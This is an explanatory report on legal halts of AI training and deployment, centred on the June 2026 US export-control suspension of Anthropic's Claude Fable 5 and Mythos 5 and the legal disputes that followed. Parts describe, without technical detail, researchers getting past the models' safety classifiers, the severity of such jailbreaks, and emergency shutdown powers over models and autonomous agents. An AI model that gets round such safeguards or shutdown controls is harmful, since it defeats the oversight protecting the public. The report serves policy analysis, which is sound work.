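# Sudden legal halts on AI training and deployment: whether they can be enforced and what effects have been measured

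## What a legal halt is and what it can be aimed at

A legal halt on artificial intelligence (AI) is a binding order from a government or court that requires a developer to stop a stated activity at once or within days. The activity may be training, the computation that produces a model, or deployment, which means making the finished model available to the public, selected customers or the developer's own staff. An order can apply to either one alone, and experience with the two kinds of order so far is very unequal.

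The United States has already forced a widely used commercial model offline. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from accessing two models made by the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. The shutdown lasted 18 days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the recall affected a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

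As of early December 2026, no government or court appears to have ordered a developer to stop a whole training run for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of the day. Florida has come closest. On 28 September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, as Stan reported in *Stop calling it safe* (2026). Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, written in October, mentions no ruling on the request. Even if granted, the injunction would let OpenAI train models once the guardrails were in place.

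### From chips to a running model

A developer trains a model by running enormous quantities of text through thousands of specialised chips, most of them from the American firm Nvidia, in a data centre that it owns or rents. *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), by the Indian law firm Remfry & Sagar, summarises how the Delhi High Court explained this process in July 2026, in a copyright suit that the news agency ANI had brought against OpenAI. In the court's account, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and the model picks up statistical patterns among them. When somebody types a question, the model composes its answer from those patterns and does not ordinarily look up the documents it learned from.

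The patterns are stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A file of weights and the model's architecture (the plan for combining those numbers) together make a working copy of the model.

A training run is any computation that sets or changes weights. The longest is usually pretraining, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes as the most expensive stage and the one in which a model gains its basic abilities. Shorter runs follow, including fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. An order against "training" would cover all of these runs, but an order against pretraining alone would let a developer keep improving a model it already had.

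Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that the total equals six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One of Nvidia's H100 chips manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice, so 10,000 of them would finish the run in about 17 days, and 750 of them in a little under eight months. Some bills contain a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which the law would apply to a model. If the threshold refers to the total, a developer cannot escape it by using fewer chips for longer. An inspector who counts chips can estimate how many FLOP they can perform per second, but not how many a run has used in total.

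Once a model is trained, its developer can host it or publish its weights. A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls or rents. Users send questions and receive answers but never hold the weights, so the provider can cut them off within hours. Anyone can copy and run an open-weight model, whose weights have been published, so no single party can switch it off. According to the newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, officials who drafted a California proposal for emergency shutdowns accept that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

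Different parties therefore control different stages, which largely determines whom an order should address. Chip makers, and the governments that license their exports, decide who gets hardware. A data-centre operator can cut off power or access. The developer starts and stops the training run and keeps the weights, and if it hosts the model, it also controls every user's access. It permanently loses that control if it publishes the weights. Models already in service can keep running during a halt on training, and a developer can still use its chips to train the next model during a halt on deployment.

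### Halts and their neighbours

Several other measures resemble a halt, and news reports often use the words loosely.

| Measure | Who decides | What happens to the activity | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | A government or court | It must stop at once or within days | The authority lifts the order, a court overturns it, or its term runs out |
| Voluntary pause | The company | It stops when, and as far as, the company chooses | The company's own decision |
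| Licence requirement | A government, case by case | It may go on only with permission | A licence, or repeal of the rule |
| Fine | A regulator or court | It may go on, at a price | Payment |
| Permanent ban | A legislature, regulator or court | It must stop, with no plan for its return | Repeal or a successful appeal |

Under a legal halt, unlike a voluntary pause, a developer can be held legally responsible for restarting. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would postpone the run further if needed. Smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News. Anthropic itself decided when the pause began,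 what it covered and the conditions for ending it. If it had started pretraining in December anyway, it would have contradicted its public statement but violated no legal order.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* stresses that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the real one. It acknowledges that the company had disclosed the delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. This is a real but limited constraint. Securities law can punish a company for misdescribing a pause to investors, but that does not oblige it to keep pausing.

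Some cases don't fit neatly into any row of the table. In November 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the platform X to stop training AI models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). This was a request rather than an order, but it carried more weight than a company's own decision to pause because the commission has enforcement powers. The request covered only that data, so X could continue training on everything else.

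Licence requirements can also have the effect of a halt. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Nvidia then put some orders from data-centre operators in the four Asian countries on hold until the government explained how companies could get the licences, according to people cited in Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). The rule permits trade under licence, but deliveries to those customers stopped. The June order against Anthropic also rested on export controls and had the effect of a halt.

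A halt with no stated way to end it is hard to tell from a ban while it lasts. Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* called the June order an "outright ban", a fair description of how it felt that weekend. "Halt" is the better word because the models became available again.

### One model or a class of models

An authority can name the model it wants stopped or describe a class of models. Naming is quick and makes the order's scope clear without any measurement, but it leaves close substitutes available. The June order named two models, and every other Anthropic model stayed available. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's leading models also stayed available, although they had shown comparable capabilities.

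A class order avoids that problem but has to define the class it covers. Training compute, measured in FLOP, is the easiest criterion to apply because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, but it is a rough guide to what the finished model can do. Capability is closer to what officials worry about, but someone has to test for it, usually after training, and the parties may disagree about what the test showed.

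The choice of test also determines how many models fall into the class. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that keep a model from helping with dangerous tasks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now directs a research centre at Georgetown University, told the Irish Times that developers cannot fully fix jailbreaks in these models. If she is right, a class defined as "models that someone can jailbreak" would include nearly all models.

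An authority can also define a halt by use or by user. Uthmeier wants minors in Florida kept off ChatGPT, which would leave the model running for adults. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it could not tell its users apart by nationality, Japan Today reported, and so everyone lost access. How narrow such an order is in practice depends on whether the provider can identify the users it covers.

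### The steps of a halt

Every halt needs a trigger, a legal power, an order to a named party, compliance with the order, a check that the activity has stopped, and conditions for lifting the order. It can fail at any of these points.

The trigger is the event or evidence that moves an authority to act. In a report of 16 November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency proposed a demanding trigger, requiring compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the proposal has no legal force unless the state's legislature acts.

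The US government had a similar gap in its legal powers in June. President Trump had recently signed an executive order that set up voluntary inspections of frontier models but did not create a power to block their release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026). Officials used export controls instead.

A court or regulator must also have jurisdiction over the party it wants to halt. OpenAI told the Delhi High Court that Indian judges had no jurisdiction over the training claim because its servers were abroad. The court rejected the argument, Remfry & Sagar report, partly because ANI had its main office in Delhi and users in India were receiving the disputed answers. A court that has jurisdiction may still see no sufficient reason to act at once. On 24 July 2026 the court refused ANI an interim measure, meaning a binding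 order before the case is decided.

A halt order has to go to someone who can carry it out. For a hosted model, that is normally the provider. For training, the order may also have to go to the cloud company that owns the chips, and the California draft would require developers to work out shutdown procedures with their cloud providers in advance. According to Al Bayan, these procedures would cover stopping training runs, disabling autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and restricting access, and independent technical bodies would test them periodically.

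It is far easier to check that deployment has stopped than that training has. When a provider withdraws a hosted public model, any customer can confirm this by trying to use it. A training run has no customers, so outsiders need verification, which means evidence that does not rest on the developer's word alone.

The terms for lifting a halt get the least attention and may matter most to the company. Under the California proposal, an order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. According to Anthropic, the June letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Without those details, a company has to guess what to fix to get the halt lifted.

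### Obedience, activity and harm

People who ask whether a halt worked may mean different things. They may want to know whether the parties named in the order complied with it, whether the activity fell among everyone who engages in it, or whether there is now less of the harm or capability that prompted the order.

Even if everyone covered by a halt complies, total activity can stay the same because customers switch to another company's model or rival developers keep training. This shift is called displacement. The harm can also stay the same, because someone intent on misuse needs only one capable model that is still running.

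In June, Anthropic obeyed the order and went further than its text required. It also said that the ability at issue, finding flaws in a given body of software, was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, the order removed two products from the market but very little capability. One company's compliance cannot show whether total use of AI fell during those days.

Displacement can also undermine a training halt, as competitors continue the work that one laboratory stops. According to a Fudan University summary of a proposal for an internationally coordinated pause, its proponents want frontier laboratories in several countries to stop together. They argue that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially while its competitors continued, so the halt would not achieve its safety aim. This argument assumes that the competitors are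 close behind and would not slow down themselves, which would have to be established in each case.

An analyst can check compliance, at least in principle, from server logs that record whether a model was running on a given day. Measuring the effect on activity or harm requires an estimate of what would have happened without the halt. For a halt on deployment, the analyst can start from how much people used the model the week before. A halt on training has no such baseline because the model did not yet exist, and the developer's own schedule may be the only evidence of when it would have been ready.

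## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had built, especially against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anyone who got around Fable 5's safeguards might therefore gain access to abilities that Anthropic had kept from the public.

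Anthropic's relations with Washington were already poor. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the June order, after learning that an organisation abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had cut it off without needing a threat.

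### From a phone call to a shutdown

On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent after Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy also stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon's role puzzled many observers because the company is a major investor in Anthropic as well as a cloud provider.

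An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying, without success, to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without providing further details. Both models were still running when the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

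All the sources for the 90-minute deadline are unnamed. Axios appears to have reported it first, on Saturday, 13 June, and Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) credits Axios. The Washington Post's *White House orders Anthropic to take down AI model Fable*, by Duncan, De Vynck and colleagues, cites two people familiar with the discussions. Some later summaries, including the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), say the deadline came with the letter. In Axios's account, it came with the phone call, more than four hours before the letter and therefore before any legal order existed.

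Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model "until further notice". He offered no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter. He did cite officials' fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

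Customers lost access to Anthropic's newest model three days after its release. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) described the blackout as "unprecedented and deeply jarring", and not only for software developers. The blackout also affected people who used the models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

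### Why Americans lost access too

The law firm Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that under American export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. To keep the models available to everyone, Anthropic would have needed licences covering all the foreign nationals who used them, including its own employees.

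Anthropic says the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would have stopped most users outside the country, but not foreign nationals inside it. A French engineer working in Boston connects from the same place as her American colleague, often through the same company account.

This is over-compliance, in which a company does more than an order requires because obeying it narrowly is impractical or risky. Anthropic would have risked prosecution by letting in one foreigner by mistake. It lost money and goodwill by shutting out millions of Americans, but the order carried no penalty for that. The company could in principle have checked passports and readmitted US citizens, but Fable stayed off for Americans too until the controls ended.

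Officials probably did not mind the wider result, since they had reportedly demanded at 1 p.m. that both models be taken down entirely. The letter's wording was narrower than that demand, but it had the same effect.

### What the two sides said about the jailbreak

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, explained the government's position on X that Saturday. He wrote that a "highly credible" partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak in Fable's guardrails, and that Dario Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said the administration then issued the export control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once the company had patched the flaw.

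Other officials gave a similar account in harsher terms. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, they called the controls a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them, and Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

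In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a small number of minor flaws, all already known. It said that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic did not object to the government having a power to block unsafe models, but it wanted that power to come from a statute and follow a transparent and fair process. It argued that this order met neither condition.

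Later tests added support for Anthropic's claim, although the company ran them itself. Several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable had found according to Amazon's report. In the post describing these tests, Anthropic also disclosed that Fable had in one case written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which the June statement had left out. Anthropic says that every model it tested could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

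Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, agreed with the company. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research, because the researchers had obtained the kind of help a model ought to give people defending their systems.

The dispute is largely about what counts as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic screens requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block anything that looks like a dangerous hacking task. As a safety margin, it sets them to block many harmless requests too. Somebody who gets past the classifiers may therefore get only an answer that was never dangerous, and Anthropic places every Fable jailbreak reported up to 30 June in that category. Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would open up a whole class of harmful abilities. So someone could have beaten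 the safeguards, as Sacks said, without getting anything harmful out of the model, as Anthropic said.

There is still a reasonable case for the government's alarm, although Anthropic has the better evidence on how much this particular bypass added to a hacker's abilities. What Amazon's researchers extracted matters less if their success was a sign that others could get further, and Anthropic itself described the model behind the safeguards as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company had also said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official told Axios that other models did not worry the government because they fell short of Mythos. That comparison concerns what Mythos can do, whereas Anthropic had named models that anyone could use to repeat what Amazon had actually shown.

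It is less clear whether Anthropic refused to act. A source close to the company told Axios that it had not refused to resolve the issue, and another said it had immediately asked what the threat was so that it could fix it. But the models were still available when the letter arrived, and that night Anthropic publicly rejected the idea that a narrow jailbreak justified a recall. These facts fit the officials' claim that Anthropic would not withdraw the models voluntarily, but they do not show that it refused to fix a flaw that had been properly explained to it.

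The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. Anthropic says it tested Fable with the government and received explicit approval to deploy it. An administration official complained that the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

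A second motive emerged over the weekend, when Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. His only source for this was one unnamed person, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it in their conversations. This suspicion would explain the letter's emphasis on foreign military intelligence better than the Amazon report does, but there is little public evidence for it.

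### Objections from experts, Congress and abroad

On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. They were concerned partly because defenders use these models to find security holes before attackers do.

Other critics worried about the precedent. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. Nolan reported that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that laboratories might become less open with the government about their models. His warning matters because officials learn about a model's weaknesses largely from companies that choose to tell them. In this case, an investor's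 report of a flaw had led to a worldwide recall within about a day.

Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two Democrats and two Republicans, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) contains twelve questions for the department. Several are about its legal authority, which export lawyers had already disputed. Others cover facts missing from the public accounts: when officials first told Anthropic of their concerns, whether they had asked it to pause or repair the model before issuing the order, and whether they had tested competing models against the same standard. The representatives also asked what would have to change before the department lifted the requirement, and who would decide.

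They asked for a reply by 26 June. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, said the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

In Europe, the jailbreak dispute attracted less interest than Washington's ability to turn off a product that Europeans used. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable. These politicians were speaking as individuals and making a case for home-grown technology that several of them would have made anyway. The European Commission's comment was milder,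 saying only that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to the website HEAL Security.

### The terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, in person or online, from the weekend onwards. The first result came on Friday, 26 June, two weeks after the order, when Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress" and no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which Anthropic describes as American. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed barred. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because officials could choose who used it.

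This letter also removed the need to check citizenship, because it covered the foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic itself. Anthropic only needed to know which organisation each account belonged to, and it already had that information.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on Tuesday, 30 June. Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. That right gives the commitments more force than ordinary promises, though none of them has a stated test for success.

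The main technical change was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't cover jailbreaks in general. The classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work. When it blocks a request, the software notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, the change satisfied the government but did little to hinder a determined hacker.

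The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers found both sets "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's experts thought well of the earlier safeguards, even though a failure of those safeguards had prompted the department's order.

In its announcement, Anthropic promised government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for research. It also began drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily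 others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on added ability. If the two sides had agreed on such a scale by June, they would at least have been arguing about the same question.

Fable returned on Wednesday, 1 July. The controls had been in force for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and Spencer Fane and others give that figure for the whole episode. Counting by calendar dates to Fable's return gives 19 days. The outage itself lasted between 18 and 19 days. Users lost Fable at about 10 p.m. on 12 June, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) had reported its return by 12:20 p.m. on 1 July. The approved users of Mythos waited about two weeks.

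### Why the order was easy to enforce

Both models ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so the government needed to send only one letter to one company. The shutdown was complete about four hours and forty minutes after the letter arrived, and no official had to enter a data centre.

The events of that Friday also allow a rough comparison between a demand and a legal order. If Axios's sources are right, Anthropic let pass the 2:30 p.m. deadline it was given by phone, but obeyed the letter the same evening, while still insisting that the government was wrong. Only the letter carried the threat of prosecution, which would have been especially unwelcome to a company that had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The threat may not fully explain why Anthropic complied, because the letter also came after hours of argument.

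Anthropic remained free to train throughout, and the new classifier that it trained during the suspension helped to end it.

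## Existing US powers to stop a model at once

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic obeyed within hours, but no court decided whether the letter was lawful. In a future halt, a developer that expected to win in court might be slower to switch a model off.

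### The two grounds for the June letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally does this by publishing rules. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a stated kind of transaction, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. Companies that defy the requirement risk heavy fines, and individuals who do so wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years.

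The department uses such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The June letter was far broader because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets officials impose a licence requirement on one company if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain foreign military-intelligence services, according to the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The section covers China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, plus a few countries that the US embargoes or lists as sponsors of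 terrorism.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the risk some factual basis. But the firm knows of no precedent for using that risk to justify requiring a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. The letter applied the same requirement to a Canadian programmer and a Chinese intelligence officer. The government's best answer is probably that a list of banned countries would achieve little, because an intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere under any name.

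The other provision was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. It expressly permits the department to impose these by informing a person that an export needs a licence. However, it applies to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. Public accounts of the June order mention no such process. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, claimed that the order needed no interagency review. His claim makes more sense if the department was relying mainly on section 744.22, which does not require that process.

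Section 744.22 allows officials to act in a day but applies to a short list of countries, while section 4817 can cover any destination once officials have identified the technology. It's doubtful that citing both grounds fixes the weaknesses of either. The department might also have had a third basis in section 4813(a)(15), a general power to tell individual exporters that they need a licence. The Office of Rep. Liccardo asked the department to confirm or deny this. That power would support the use of a letter, but the department would still have to show that it was controlling an export.

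Congress also stated as policy in the Act that export controls the United States imposes alone are generally less effective when foreign suppliers widely offer the same item, and that officials should limit their use (U.S. Code, *Title 50*, 2021). Anthropic's finding that a Chinese model could identify the same software flaws as Fable is directly relevant. But this policy is general guidance, and a judge would be unlikely to strike down an order for giving it too little weight.

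The disagreement about comparable models reflects two ways of deciding when to control a model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, contrasts controlling a model for what it adds to an adversary's existing options with controlling any model that has a sensitive ability. Anthropic's comparisons with rival models are close to decisive under the first approach but hardly matter under the second. Hoefer thinks the second is easier for agencies to administer, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do, but it could eventually cover nearly every frontier model. Supporters of the second approach also have a serious argument about timing, because a government cannot recall a dangerous ability once it has spread.

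### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

The Act defines an export as either sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or refugee, so a green-card holder at Anthropic could keep using both models.

The government's theory depends on what it was controlling. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the model's weights, its answers, and any use of the running model.

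He thinks the weights fit export law best because they are an identifiable piece of technology. But controlling them would have little effect on users, since the weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers. It would mostly affect foreign employees who work with the weights directly, including some researchers Anthropic might need to fix the flaw that worried officials.

The model's answers are a more promising target. The Act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". Rozenshtein argues that if Mythos tells somebody how to build or use a controlled hacking tool, that answer could count as technology, and sending it to a foreigner could count as an export. But most answers, such as a translated email or a recipe, aren't controlled technology, even if the same model could also write an attack program.

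The government could justify blocking every answer only by arguing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous ones. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible but thinks a blanket ban depends on how well the filters worked, which is disputed.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. It mainly objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models, not their answers, and did not say which controlled items those answers might help somebody make. It also points out that the answers did not exist when Lutnick wrote the letter. In 2016 the bureau explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it, and an answer that nobody has requested looks like potential access at most.

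The remaining theory, and the broadest, is that using the model is itself an export. The bureau's past advice is a serious problem for the government here. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that letting customers use software remotely is not an export if they receive no underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. Fable's users receive text, not the model's weights, architecture or code.

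The government could reply that a user can copy much of a model's ability without seeing any of those things. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so the company would find it awkward to dismiss the risk.

The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that if the possibility of such laborious extraction does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat one. The analogy isn't exact, since distillation can transfer valuable abilities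 without recovering the original weights. But the exclusion does show that the bureau has not previously treated the possibility of extraction as enough to count as a release.

The available arguments against the broadest theory are stronger than those for it. The theory about answers could survive in court, but it would support a narrower order, such as a ban on giving foreigners working attack code.

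The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, adds some weight to this conclusion. It would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), five months before the order against Anthropic. Lawmakers would have had little reason to create that power if the bureau already had it. But judges are wary of using a later bill to interpret an older law, and some members may have wanted only to remove any doubt.

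The remote access bill had still passed only the House in late November, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three other bills on chips and chip-making equipment to the annual defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* does not mention the remote access bill among them.

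Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for published software, though this argument looks weaker than the Harvard essay suggests. The essay calls it plausible because Fable was available to the public. But the regulations treat software as published when anyone can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Fable's users could only send it questions, and Mythos was never public. The exception fits open-weight models much better, which oddly means a developer could put a model largely beyond export control by publishing its weights.

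The department could avoid some of these problems next time by writing a proper rule. The Biden administration created a control on model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. Mayer Brown suggests the bureau could instead place models with stated technical features in a temporary category for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance which models were at risk of a halt.

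### Challenging an order in court

Anthropic did not sue over the June letter, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had developers in Canada who lost access to Fable. It filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order. It told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, and said it would also seek a preliminary order to stop enforcement during the case.

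Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported, and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Its Canadian staff probably strengthened its standing to sue. The letter plainly covered them, whereas the government could have said that Americans lost access because of Anthropic's own choice.

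The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed suit. On 7 July, Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether remote use is an export.

A developer that did sue would start at a disadvantage, because Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act in section 4821 of Title 50. People who challenge a federal agency usually rely on that act, which lets judges overturn decisions that are arbitrary or badly explained. A company can still argue that officials acted wholly outside their powers, but that claim is much harder to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend export restrictions on a Chinese textile company. It held that such a challenger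 must show that the agency violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, not just that its interpretation was doubtful.

The harder test weakens the arguments about prompts. Anthropic might win an ordinary case by citing the bureau's old advisory opinions, because an agency normally has to explain why it has changed its mind. Under the harder test, Anthropic would need to show that the Act itself clearly excludes remote access, and the definition of an export does not mention it. The public-comment requirement in section 4817 is a more explicit limit, but it would help Anthropic only if the government could not defend the letter under section 744.22 alone.

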